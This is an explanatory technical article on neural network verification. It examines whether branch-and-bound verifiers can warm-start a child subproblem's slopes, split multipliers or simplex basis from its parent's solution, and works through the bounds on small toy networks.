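# Warm-starting the bounds of child subproblems from their parent in neural network verification

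## What does a verifier optimize at each node of its search?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some region. The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier. Given a photograph that the network labels correctly, the goal is to prove that changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε never alters the label. Testing can find a failure, but the region contains too many images for testing to rule one out.

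A complete verifier gives a definite yes or no if it has enough time. Most of the fast ones search by splitting the problem into subproblems, computing a lower bound on each, and splitting again wherever the bound is too weak. Many of them compute each bound with a short optimization run, and one proof can take hundreds of thousands of these runs on nearly identical problems. Warm-starting a run means beginning it from the result of an earlier one.

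### The problem and the search

Suppose a verifier must prove that a network f with a single output satisfies f(x) > 0 for every x in a box, which is a set of inputs whose coordinates each lie between a lower and an upper limit. Robustness fits this form because the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label is a linear function of the network's outputs. A verifier can therefore fold the subtraction into the last layer, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does. The property holds exactly when the minimum of f over the box is above 0.

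Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete for these networks, which alternate linear layers with ReLUs. A ReLU outputs y = max(0, z) for an input z, so it passes positive values through and turns negative ones into 0. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear but not convex. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions that Reluplex, an early exact method, can need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

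Branch and bound relies on the fact that a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known. For each ReLU, the verifier keeps intermediate bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier may split it by creating two child subproblems, one with the added constraint z ≥ 0 and the other with z < 0. That ReLU is linear in each child. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, write a subproblem as the original box together with the list of split constraints made so far. Each subproblem is a node of a tree whose root is the original problem.

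The verifier then computes a lower bound on f at each node. A bound above 0 proves the property there, so the verifier drops the node. Otherwise it splits another unstable ReLU. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast and Complete*, the lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest bound among the leaves, and the search ends when that bound rises above 0 or the verifier finds an input that violates the property. With N unstable ReLUs, the tree could have 2^N leaves. At such a leaf nothing non-linear remains and a linear program gives the exact answer, but in practice a verifier either finishes or runs out of time long before it gets that deep. The verifier's success therefore depends almost entirely on the bounds at nodes where many ReLUs are still unstable. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) calls computing these bounds the main bottleneck of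 branch and bound.

### The triangle relaxation

To get a bound at such a node, the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU by something convex that contains it. The standard choice is the triangle relaxation, which Salman and colleagues credit to Ehlers (2017). It keeps three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With z on the horizontal axis, the two lower inequalities follow the ReLU itself, and the upper one is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU considered alone. The triangle's size depends on l and u, which is why tight intermediate bounds matter so much.

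With every unstable ReLU relaxed in this way, minimizing f becomes a linear program. Its optimum is at most the true minimum, because every real input and its activations still satisfy the constraints, and the relaxation also allows some combinations that the network cannot produce. Early branch-and-bound verifiers ran an off-the-shelf solver on this program at each node, which gives a good bound but is slow and hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

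Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how good the relaxation is when solved exactly. They computed the largest perturbation that the relaxation could certify as harmless and compared it with the smallest harmful perturbation that a gradient-based attack could find. The attack's perturbation was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the one certified by a method that needs less computation, and the exact solution improved on that method only slightly. Better optimization alone will therefore not close the gap on networks like theirs, so the verifier has to split.

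### Why any setting of the parameters gives a valid bound

Faster verifiers work on the dual of the linear program instead of solving it directly. The verifier removes a constraint and adds a term to the objective that penalizes violations, scaled by a multiplier. It then minimizes over the larger set that remains. The added term is zero or negative at any point that satisfies the removed constraint, so the new minimum cannot exceed the old one. This property, called weak duality, holds for every allowed choice of multipliers, so a bad choice gives a loose lower bound but still a valid one.

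*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) points out that dual methods keep a feasible dual solution throughout, so a verifier can stop them at any moment and still have a valid lower bound on the minimum of f. Further optimization only tightens that bound. An ordinary minimizer of f, if stopped early, returns a value that f attains somewhere in the box. This value is an upper bound on the minimum, so it doesn't rule out lower values elsewhere in the box.

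Verifiers differ in which variables they adjust. Those built on Lagrangian decomposition adjust a decomposition multiplier (ρ) on the constraint that two layers' copies of the same activation must agree. Verifiers like alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's 2021 verification competition, adjust a slope (α) for each unstable ReLU and, once there are splits, a non-negative split multiplier (β) for each split constraint. The slope is the simplest of these to follow through a network.

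A slope comes from combining the triangle's two lower edges, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by α and the second by 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1, and adding them gives y ≥ αz, a single line through the origin that never rises above the ReLU. The weights are the linear program's dual variables, rescaled to sum to 1. If γ is the multiplier for y ≥ z and μ is the multiplier for y ≥ 0, then the matching slope is α = γ/(μ + γ). Wang and colleagues use this conversion to show that their method can reach the linear program's exact optimum, provided that the intermediate bounds stay fixed and the parameters are optimal.

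### How the bound travels back through the network

Backward bound propagation computes a bound from a set of slopes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the present form of the method, called CROWN. It starts at the output, where f is an exact linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, and rewrites that function layer by layer until it depends only on the input.

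Take a ReLU with output y, and let A be the coefficient on y in the current expression. The verifier wants to replace A·y by something linear in z that is never larger. Which line it needs depends on the sign of A:

- If A ≥ 0, a smaller y makes the expression smaller, so the verifier uses the lower line and puts αz in place of y.
- If A < 0, a larger y makes the expression smaller, so it uses the upper line and puts u(z − l)/(u − l) in place of y.

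A stable ReLU needs no choice, because its output is exactly z or 0. Once the whole layer is written in terms of z, the verifier substitutes the linear formula that produced z from the layer before, collects the new coefficients, and repeats. The result is the inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + c, which holds for every x in the box. The verifier minimizes the right-hand side without a search by setting each coordinate of x to its lower limit if the matching entry of a is non-negative and to its upper limit if the entry is negative, then evaluating a·x + c at that corner.

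Under the sign rule, a ReLU's stored slope does not affect the bound when its coefficient A is negative. But A depends on the slopes of later layers, so changing those slopes can make A positive, and the stored slope then affects the bound. This matters when anything stored at one node is reused at another.

The verifier still has to choose the slopes, and a default rule does this with little computation. Huchette and colleagues describe it as choosing between the lines y = 0 and y = z to minimize the area between the upper and lower lines. For a general slope α, that area is (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2. This is linear in α, so one of the two extremes always attains the minimum. The slope is 1 when u is at least −l and 0 otherwise (at u = −l the two areas are equal, and slope 1 is a convention). The rule ignores what f is and where in the network the ReLU sits. It was still an improvement in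 2018, when the method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison forced the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. Letting the two slopes differ raised the certified bounds by up to 26%.

A verifier can optimize the slopes, but this takes a lot of computation. The final bound is a function of all the slopes, and automatic differentiation gives its gradient. Xu and colleagues use gradient ascent and clip every slope to the interval from 0 to 1 after each step. By weak duality, the slopes at each step give a valid bound.

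They also let the intermediate bounds improve as the slopes change, since l and u in the deeper layers come from the same kind of propagation. A linear-programming solver cannot do this because it has to fix its triangle relaxations before it begins. In one of their examples, the optimized bound soon became tighter than the bound from a linear program built with the unoptimized intermediate bounds. Optimizing the intermediate bounds makes the function no longer concave, so gradient ascent may not reach the best value, but the resulting bound is still sound.

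### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand shows all of this at work. It has one input x in the box [−1, 1] and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

The function equals 0.1 for x below 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5, and stays there. Its true minimum is 0.1, so the property f(x) > 0 holds.

The verifier does not know this and goes by the recipe. The first ReLU has input x, with l = −1 and u = 1. The second has input x − 0.5, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. Both are unstable. The coefficient on the first ReLU is +1, so the verifier uses the lower line αx. The coefficient on the second is −1, so it uses the upper line, which is 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25(x + 1). Putting both in gives

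f(x) ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15

and the minimum of that over [−1, 1] is −|α − 0.25| − 0.15. One parameter is left to optimize:

| Slope α of the first ReLU | Linear lower bound on f | Input where it is lowest | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25x − 0.15 | x = 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | everywhere | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25x − 0.15 | x = −1 | −0.40 |
| 1 (default rule) | 0.75x − 0.15 | x = −1 | −0.90 |

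All four are valid lower bounds on f, but some are much tighter than others. Because u = −l, the default rule sets the slope to 1, which gives a root bound of −0.90. The best slope, 0.25, gives −0.15.

An optimizer takes a few steps to get from one to the other. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran 20 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient method, with a step size for the slopes that started at 0.1 and shrank by 2% per iteration. On the toy network, the gradient is constant while the slope α is above 0.25, so Adam moves α by the full step size each time. After eight iterations, the slope has fallen from 1 to about 0.254 and the bound has risen to about −0.154.

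Further iterations won't improve the bound much, because −0.15 is also the optimum of the triangle relaxation. The remaining error occurs at x = 0, where the true value of the second ReLU is 0 but its upper line allows 0.25. This accounts for the whole difference between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1. The only adjustable slope belongs to the other ReLU, so adjusting it cannot remove this error. A bound of −0.15 neither proves nor refutes f(x) > 0, so the verifier has to split.

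### What an iteration costs, and how often a verifier pays for it

Each optimizer iteration propagates bounds through the network to get the current bound, then differentiates that bound to get the gradient for the next step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, say that one propagation takes about as long as an ordinary backward gradient pass. An iteration therefore takes roughly as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network, the same order of work as one training step on one example. This is a small amount of computation, and it suits a GPU. Xu and colleagues estimate that their optimized bounds take a tenth to a hundredth of the time needed to solve a linear program.

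The optimization requires a lot of computation because the verifier repeats it for so many subproblems. Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on three small image classifiers, with 100 properties for each and a limit of one hour per property. On their Base network, their best configuration went through about 208,000 branches per property on average. At 20 iterations per branch, that is about four million iterations per property. The GPU processed about a thousand subproblems at once, and the average running time was just under two minutes.

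The load varies widely between problems. On the Deep network, the same configuration needed about 41 branches. Other optimizers need more steps at every node. Wang and colleagues note that Lagrangian decomposition typically takes hundreds of iterations to get close to the linear program's solution.

A verifier's iteration budget is the number of steps it allows on each subproblem. A small budget reduces the compute per node but leaves the bounds loose, and each node whose bound does not exceed 0 must be split into two more. A large budget wastes steps on nodes that would need a split anyway, such as the toy network's root. Reaching the same bound in fewer steps would ease this tradeoff, and the most obvious way to try is to change where the optimizer starts.

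### Warm and cold starts

When a verifier creates a child node, it has to give the child's parameters initial values. A cold start sets them by a default rule, such as the area rule for slopes, that ignores what the optimizer found at the parent. A warm start copies the parent's optimized values. In both cases, the initial values give the child a lower bound, called its starting bound, before the optimizer takes a step. If the starting bound is already above 0, the node needs no iterations.

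The argument for copying is that parent and child are almost the same problem. They share the network's weights, the input box, and the parent's split constraints. The child adds one constraint, which fixes the sign of the input to the ReLU that the verifier just split.

A parent and child often share nearly all their intermediate bounds as well. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing these bounds at every node took too much computation on their models, so they compute them once at the root and then update only the bounds of split neurons. This makes some bounds looser but lets the verifier get through many more nodes in the same time. Each unstable ReLU that has not been split then keeps the same triangle in the child as in the parent.

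If the verifier splits the toy network's second ReLU and leaves the first one's intermediate bounds at −1 and 1, a warm start gives the first ReLU a slope of 0.25 in both children, while a cold start resets it to 1.

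## Is the parent's solution still valid for the child, and is its bound at least as good?

Copying the parent's values into a child seems safe, because the child covers only part of the parent's inputs. Whether it is safe depends on which of these claims one has in mind:

- The child's starting bound is a true lower bound on f over the child's inputs.
- The best bound the child can reach is at least as high as the best bound the parent could reach.
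- The child's starting bound is at least as high as the bound the parent finished with.

The parent's solution is always valid for the child. The child's best bound is at least as good as the parent's under mild conditions on the intermediate bounds. The child's starting bound matters most for a warm start, because a child that starts below its parent's bound needs its first iterations just to get back to it. With Lagrangian decomposition, the starting bound is at least as good as the parent's, but it can be worse for slopes and split multipliers.

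### Inherited values are always allowed

By weak duality, any allowed parameter values give a valid bound, so the parent's values only need to be allowed in the child. They are, because the allowed ranges are the same at every node: a slope must lie between 0 and 1, a split multiplier must be non-negative, and a decomposition multiplier can be any real number.

Any value of the decomposition multiplier ρ gives a valid bound, according to De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) prove a matching theorem for slopes and split multipliers in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. The theorem holds for any set of splits, any slopes between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multipliers. Their verifier also adds cutting planes, which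 are extra linear constraints inferred from subproblems it has already proved. Without the cutting planes, the theorem reduces to the Beta-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues.

A verifier could therefore fill a child's parameters with values from a distant branch, or with random numbers in the right range, and still prove only true statements. Intermediate bounds, however, hold only for a particular set of inputs, so a child can reuse its parent's bounds but not its sibling's. If the toy network's first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0 and the second ReLU's input is at least −0.5. In the sibling where the first ReLU is inactive, that input can be as low as −1.5, so a relaxation built on −0.5 would exclude activations that can actually occur.

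### The best bound a child can reach

Splitting a ReLU replaces its triangle with one of the triangle's edges. The active child keeps the edge from (0, 0) to (u, u), where y = z, and the inactive child keeps the edge from (l, 0) to (0, 0), where y = 0. The parent's relaxation therefore allows every combination of activations that the child's allows, so the child's minimum cannot be lower than the parent's.

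This argument holds only if the child keeps the limits l and u on the split ReLU's input, since the line y = z leaves the triangle once z exceeds u. The other ReLUs' intermediate bounds must also be no looser than at the parent.

De Palma and colleagues describe branch and bound as exploiting a guarantee that a subproblem's lower bound is at least as tight as its parent's. This holds when both bounds are exact minima of the relaxation, which a linear-programming solver returns. But their verifier, BaDNB, generally stops its solvers before they converge, and the guarantee for exact minima does not by itself extend to the resulting bounds. A separate argument is needed to show that starting the child from its parent's solution gives a bound at least as tight as the parent's.

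### With Lagrangian decomposition, the starting bound cannot fall

For a fixed ρ, a Lagrangian-decomposition verifier minimizes the network's output plus the differences between the layers' copies of each activation, weighted by ρ. Each layer's copies have to satisfy only that layer's constraints. The minimum is the bound q(ρ).

The comparison between parent and child is worked out here from the definitions that De Palma and colleagues give. Let v stand for all the copies together, L(v, ρ) for the output plus the charges, S for the set of v that the parent allows, and S′ for the set that the child allows. The function L contains the network's weights and ρ but not the limits l and u, so it is the same function at both nodes. The split shrinks one ReLU's triangle to an edge, so S′ lies inside S. Then

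q_child(ρ) = min over S′ of L(v, ρ) ≥ min over S of L(v, ρ) = q_parent(ρ).

The inequality holds for every ρ, including one the parent's optimizer reached after only a few steps. A child that inherits ρ therefore never starts below its parent's final bound.

The same definitions show which child's bound improves at the start. De Palma and colleagues point out that each unstable ReLU's part of the minimization is a small linear program, so its minimum lies at one of the triangle's three corners: (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u). The active child loses the corner (l, 0) and the inactive child loses (u, u). If the parent's minimum was at (l, 0) alone, the active child starts with a higher bound than the parent's, and the inactive child starts at exactly the parent's bound. If the minimum was at (0, 0), which both children keep, both start at the parent's bound. With the other intermediate bounds unchanged,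 at least one child always starts at exactly the parent's bound, and only further optimization of ρ can improve that child's bound.

### How a split multiplier enters the propagated bound

Verifiers that propagate bounds backward do not keep separate copies of the activations. They treat a split ReLU as an exact linear function and need the split multiplier β to use the constraint on the ReLU's input.

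As before, let A be the coefficient on the ReLU's output y when the backward pass reaches it. In the active child, z ≥ 0 and y = z. The verifier adds −βz to the expression, which is zero or negative wherever the constraint holds, so the bound stays valid, and the coefficient on z becomes A − β. In the inactive child, z ≤ 0 and y = 0, so the verifier adds +βz and the coefficient on z is β.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem gives the same result. They propagate the coefficient with its sign reversed and use separate symbols for the multipliers of active and inactive splits. Without cutting planes, undoing the sign change gives A minus the multiplier for an active split and the multiplier alone for an inactive one. A split ReLU adds no constant of its own in their formula, as here.

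β is also the multiplier that the child's linear program attaches to the split constraint. Copying its optimal value into β, alongside the matching slopes, extends Wang and colleagues' result to nodes with splits: with fixed intermediate bounds, the child's propagated bound can equal its linear program's optimum. The ordering of the best bounds therefore carries over to these verifiers: somewhere in the child's parameter space is a setting at least as good as the parent's best.

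We still need to check whether the child starts at such a setting. The table, derived here from the propagation rules, lists the options at each node for the ReLU that the verifier splits. In it, s is the upper line's slope u/(u − l), which lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Node | Coefficient on z | Range of the coefficient | Constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, A ≥ 0 | Aα | from 0 to A | 0 |
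| Parent, A < 0 | As | one value, between A and 0 | −Asl, which is negative |
| Active child | A − β | anything up to A | 0 |
| Inactive child | β | anything from 0 up | 0 |

A is the same in parent and child if the child inherits all the other parameters, because the backward pass processes the later layers before it reaches the split ReLU.

### A multiplier that reproduces the parent's bound

When A is non-negative, both children can reach every coefficient the parent could. The active child matches the parent if A − β = Aα, which gives β = A(1 − α). The inactive child matches it if β = Aα. Both values are allowed because they are non-negative. If the intermediate bounds have not changed, the child's pass from that point back to the input is identical to the parent's, so the child starts at exactly the parent's bound.

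The parent has no multiplier for the new constraint, so the obvious default is β = 0. This removes the constraint's effect on the child's bound, but the ReLU is still treated as linear. For the active child, this means using y = z over the whole box, including inputs where z is negative and the true output is 0. Each child's starting bound is what the parent would have had with that ReLU's slope fixed at 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). If the parent's optimizer had already found the best slope for that ReLU, neither bound can be higher than the parent's, and either may be much lower.

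The toy network shows how far the bound can fall. Suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU, whose input is x, and leaves the second ReLU's intermediate bounds alone. Here A = 1 and the parent's optimized slope is 0.25. The second ReLU still contributes its upper line, 0.25(x + 1), so the children's linear bounds are:

- active child: f(x) ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.15
- inactive child: f(x) ≥ (β − 0.25)x − 0.15

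Over the box [−1, 1], the minimum is −|0.75 − β| − 0.15 for the active child and −|β − 0.25| − 0.15 for the inactive child. With β = 0, they start at −0.90 and −0.40, the same values the root had with slopes 1 and 0, although their parent had reached −0.15. With the matching multipliers, β = 0.75 for the active child and β = 0.25 for the inactive child, both start at −0.15.

The children's bounds stay at −0.15, because that is the best either child can reach with these intermediate bounds. This equals the parent's best bound, so the split has not improved the bound yet.

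Lagrangian decomposition gives the same −0.15 without requiring a choice of multiplier. In this formulation, the parent's solution has ρ = −0.25 for the first ReLU, so the term for that ReLU in the minimization is y − 0.25z. This term equals 0.25 at the corner (z, y) = (−1, 0), 0 at (0, 0) and 0.75 at (1, 1). Its minimum is at (0, 0), which belongs to both children.

This example also affects how to read a split multiplier. Zhou and colleagues take a positive multiplier as a sign that fixing the ReLU's state helps tighten the bound, and a zero multiplier as a sign that it may not currently be helping. They therefore shorten their cutting planes by keeping every split with a positive multiplier and dropping some of the zero-multiplier splits that improved the bound least. They then recompute the bound to check whether the proof still holds.

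In the toy network, the multipliers 0.75 and 0.25 are positive and optimal, yet undoing the split would not loosen the bound, since the parent's bound is also −0.15. A positive multiplier measures how much the bound would loosen if the verifier dropped the constraint but still treated the ReLU as linear. Undoing the split also restores the triangle, which can make up the whole loss. The recomputation keeps Zhou and colleagues' method sound, but their rule may retain some splits that it could drop.

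The gap between the starting bound and the best bound can also be infinite. Suppose the verifier takes the toy network's inactive child, where x < 0, and makes the second ReLU active, which requires x ≥ 0.5. No input satisfies both constraints. If the second ReLU's multiplier is β and the first one's is 1 + β, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.6 + 0.5β, which grows without limit. With the inherited 0.25 on the first ReLU and 0 on the new split, the starting bound is still −0.15, and the optimizer has to establish that the subproblem is empty.

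De Palma and colleagues added a test for such cases in some of their experiments. They also computed an upper limit on the output over each subproblem and discarded the subproblem if its lower bound exceeded that limit. This made the search trees modestly smaller but the running times slightly longer.

### When the coefficient is negative

If A is negative, the parent uses the upper line, and its coefficient As lies strictly between A and 0. With a non-negative β, the active child's coefficient is at most A and the inactive child's is at least 0, so neither can match the parent's. In the active child, solving A − β = As gives β = A(1 − s), which is negative, and a negative multiplier would make the bound invalid. Each child's coefficient is closest to the parent's when β = 0.

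When A is negative and the network has one hidden layer, β = 0 is safe. The upper line lies on or above both y = z and y = 0 for every z between l and u. Multiplying by a negative A reverses the order, so Az and 0 are both at least as large as the parent's expression As(z − l). With one hidden layer, z is an exact linear function of the input and stays between l and u throughout the box. The child's linear bound is therefore at least as high as the parent's at every input, and so is its minimum. The toy network's second ReLU has A = −1. If the verifier splits that ReLU instead and keeps the inherited slope of 0.25 for the first, both children start at −0.15 with β = 0, which equals the parent's bound.

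Deeper networks do not have this guarantee. The backward pass continues by replacing z with lines from earlier layers, and those lines can take z outside its own limits. Beyond u, the line y = z is above the parent's upper line, and the comparison reverses. A small example, constructed here, has

f(x) = −ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) − 0.25x

for x in [−1, 1]. The last term can reach the output through ReLUs that are always active. The outer ReLU has input z = 0.5 − ReLU(x), with exact limits l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, and its coefficient is −1.

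The parent replaces the outer ReLU with its upper line, 0.5(z + 0.5), and the inner one with αx, which gives f(x) ≥ (0.5α − 0.25)x − 0.5. The best slope is α = 0.5 and the bound is −0.5. This is the true minimum, so a real verifier would have no reason to split here. If we split anyway and keep the inherited slope with β = 0, the active child has f(x) ≥ 0.25x − 0.5, and its starting bound is −0.75, which is worse than the parent's −0.5.

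A positive β only lowers the bound further. The loss comes from x = −1, where the inherited slope sets the inner ReLU to −0.5 and therefore z to 1, twice its upper limit. The child can recover a bound of −0.5 only by changing the inner ReLU's slope from 0.5 to 0.25, since no choice of β is enough on its own.

Lagrangian decomposition avoids this loss. De Palma and colleagues prove that for any bound from backward propagation through ReLUs, some ρ gives exactly the same bound, and that one backward pass is enough to compute that ρ. For the parent in this example, ρ is 0.5 at the outer ReLU, so that ReLU's part of the minimization is 0.5z − y, which equals −0.25 at both (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The active child keeps the second corner, and its bound stays at −0.5. The decomposition explicitly keeps each layer's copy of z between l and u, whereas backward propagation uses those limits only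 to draw the upper line.

### Choosing the value for a new multiplier

If A is non-negative, the algebra suggests setting β to A(1 − α) in the active child and Aα in the inactive one. If A is negative, β can be set to 0 in both. This takes almost no extra computation because the parent's last backward pass has already produced A, but the verifier must store A along with the slope.

A verifier that always uses β = 0 remains sound. It also need not report a worse bound than the parent's, because the parent's bound is valid for the child and can be reused. However, its search for a better bound starts from a lower point.

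The matching values guarantee the starting bound only if the intermediate bounds stay the same, and verifiers differ in when they recompute those bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes tightening them after each split as a way to slow the growth of the search tree. De Palma and colleagues note that an earlier verifier, BaBSR, also updates them after every split. A split can affect every later layer, so this may require thousands of bound computations per subproblem on a medium-sized convolutional network. BaDNB computes the intermediate bounds only at the root.

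The subset argument for Lagrangian decomposition still holds with tighter intermediate bounds. The triangle for a narrower interval lies inside the triangle for a wider one, so the child's set shrinks further. The verifier must keep the tighter of the old and new bounds, because rerunning an approximate method can produce a looser one.

For slopes and split multipliers, tightening changes which β is best. In the toy network, the split on the first ReLU determines the sign of x. In the active child, the second ReLU's limits become −0.5 and 0.5, and its upper line falls to 0.5x. In the inactive child, the second ReLU is never active, so its output is 0. If the verifier still minimizes over the whole box [−1, 1], the bounds are as follows.

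| Child of the split on the first ReLU | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with matching β | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, old intermediate bounds | −0.90 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Inactive, old intermediate bounds | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Active, tightened | −0.40 | −0.15 | 0.10, at β = 0.5 |
| Inactive, tightened | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.10, at β = 0 |

With tightening, this one split is enough to prove the property, since both children can reach a bound of 0.10. The inactive child's bound is 0.10 without any iterations if β starts at 0, but if β starts at the matching value, the bound starts at −0.15 and the optimizer has to lower β.

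Tightening can also give the child a worse starting bound than its parent's. For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], and the network has a second ReLU with input x − 0.5 and weight 0 in the output. With slope 0, the parent's bound is 0. The verifier then makes the second ReLU active, so that x ≥ 0.5, and tightens the first ReLU's limits. The first ReLU is now always active, so the verifier replaces it with x. Because the second ReLU's coefficient is 0, its matching multiplier is also 0, and the child starts at −1. Raising that multiplier to 1 gives 0.5, the child's true minimum.

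## What do linear-programming and mixed-integer solvers carry from one node to the next?

The off-the-shelf solvers in early branch-and-bound verifiers record which constraints determined the parent's optimum, so they can resume from it without a rule for choosing the new split multiplier. Mixed-integer solvers routinely use this record to save work between nodes. Neural network verifiers have used it much less, and many update their relaxations in a way that makes it harder to use.

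### What a simplex basis records

If a linear program over a bounded region has an optimum, at least one optimal point is a corner of the region, and the simplex method searches for one by moving from corner to corner. To describe a corner, the solver writes the constraints as equations Ax = b, with a slack variable for each inequality, and gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. With m equations, a basis is a set of m variables whose columns in A are linearly independent. Every variable outside the basis sits at one of its limits, and the equations then determine the values of the variables in the basis. The basis is only a list of labels, so it takes little memory.

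Let B be the matrix of basic columns and c_B the objective coefficients of the basic variables. The solver computes a multiplier for each equation, π = c_B B⁻¹, and a reduced cost c_j − πA_j for each variable j outside the basis. The reduced cost is the rate at which the objective changes as that variable moves away from its limit. An optimal basis passes two tests:

- It is primal feasible: the basic variables lie within their limits.
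- It is dual feasible: moving any other variable off its limit would not lower the objective.

The reduced costs depend on c and A but not on b or the limits, so tightening a limit can break primal feasibility but not dual feasibility. When the solver adds a constraint, it puts the constraint's slack variable into the basis, which gives the constraint a multiplier of zero and leaves every other reduced cost unchanged. The parent's corner may violate the new constraint, but the basis is still dual feasible.

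The dual simplex method starts from such a basis. It brings a violated constraint into the set that defines the corner, drops another, and repeats until no constraint is violated. Each exchange is called a pivot, and no pivot lowers the bound. Steffy and Wolter report in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* that branch-and-bound solvers typically solve node programs this way, starting from the parent's optimal basis, and often need only a few pivots.

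### One pivot on the toy network

The toy network's root program has three variables: the input x and the two ReLU outputs, y₁ and y₂. Its optimum of −0.15 lies at x = 0, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.25, where three constraints hold with equality:

- y₁ ≥ 0, with multiplier 0.75
- y₁ ≥ x, with multiplier 0.25
- y₂ ≤ 0.25(x + 1), the second ReLU's upper line, with multiplier 1

The first two multipliers give the optimal slope of 0.25 found earlier. If the verifier splits the second ReLU, the inactive child adds y₂ ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.5. The parent's corner has y₂ = 0.25, which violates y₂ ≤ 0, so the dual simplex method raises that constraint's multiplier, t, from 0. To keep the multipliers consistent with the objective, it changes the other three to 0.75 + 0.25t, 0.25 − 0.25t and 1 − t. At t = 1 the last two reach zero, and the method drops one of their constraints. The bound rises by t times the violation,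 from −0.15 to 0.10, and the new corner satisfies every constraint.

The active child adds the constraints x ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ x − 0.5. The parent's corner violates the second by 0.75, and one pivot on that constraint raises the bound to 0.60. One pivot per child is enough to prove the property.

Both children start at exactly −0.15. The linear program here keeps the triangle's constraints and adds to them, so the parent's multipliers still apply when the new ones start at zero. In backward propagation, starting the new multipliers at zero could lose much of the parent's bound. Steffy and Wolter state the general rule that a dual solution feasible at the root is feasible at every node once the multipliers of the added constraints are set to zero.

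The solver can compute this starting bound before any pivot. *(Re)using Dual Information in MILP* (Christophel, Güzelsoy and Pólik, 2014) gives a formula that turns any dual solution into a valid lower bound, provided all its terms are finite. The formula multiplies each constraint's multiplier by the constraint's lower limit if the multiplier is positive and by its upper limit if negative, does the same with each variable's reduced cost and limits, and adds the products. A child's tighter limits go directly into this sum.

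The formula also helps with rounding error, which can leave a solver's multipliers slightly infeasible. If every variable has finite limits, as in a network with a bounded input region, the solver can correct for the error by adjusting the multipliers on those limits. Steffy and Wolter show that the bound then loosens by an amount that depends on the sizes of the error and the limits.

### When the parent's basis is less useful

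The documentation for Gurobi, a commercial solver widely used in verification, specifies which changes to a program allow the solver to reuse a basis. The table applies those rules to the changes a verifier makes.

| Change to the program | What the old basis keeps | How Gurobi restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Split added as new constraints | Dual feasibility | Dual simplex |
| Tighter limit on a variable | Dual feasibility | Dual simplex |
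| New objective over the same relaxation | Primal feasibility | Primal simplex |
| New coefficients in the relaxation | Neither, in general | Usually from scratch |

The last row causes the trouble because an unstable ReLU's upper line has the coefficient u/(u − l) on z, so recomputing the intermediate bounds changes the matrix A. In the toy network's child where the first ReLU is active, tightening the second ReLU's bounds raised that coefficient from 0.25 to 0.5. In a deep network, one early split can change thousands of coefficients in later layers.

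The parent's multipliers are still usable after such a change, because Christophel and colleagues' formula works with any dual solution. The resulting bound is valid but may be lower than the parent's. A verifier could also keep the old upper line, which remains valid, and add the tighter one as a new constraint. The basis then stays dual feasible, but the program grows with every update, so each pivot takes more computation.

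Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, benefit less from a previous solution. They approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible region, so an old optimum on the boundary is a poor starting point. LINDO Systems' barrier solver cannot use a previous solution, according to the documentation for the *REOPTB* setting. Warm starts for these methods exist but take extra work. In *A new warmstarting strategy for the primal-dual column generation method*, Gondzio and González-Brevis solve auxiliary linear programs to restore primal and dual feasibility after the problem changes.

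Search order also affects which basis the solver holds. A verifier that always takes the subproblem with the lowest bound may jump to a distant part of the tree, leaving the solver with the basis of an unrelated node. *Branch-cut(-price) node LP warm start*, a question on Gurobi's support forum, describes this problem. Its writer tried storing a basis with each node, but this appeared to fail because Gurobi expects a complete basis for the modified program. A child with one added constraint needs one more entry than its parent stored.

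### Do verifiers reuse a basis between nodes?

De Palma and colleagues warm-started Gurobi in tests without branching. For each image, they computed nine output bounds, one for each wrong label, and started each program from the previous one. The programs share a relaxation but optimize different outputs. Changing the objective in this way preserves primal feasibility, whereas a split preserves dual feasibility.

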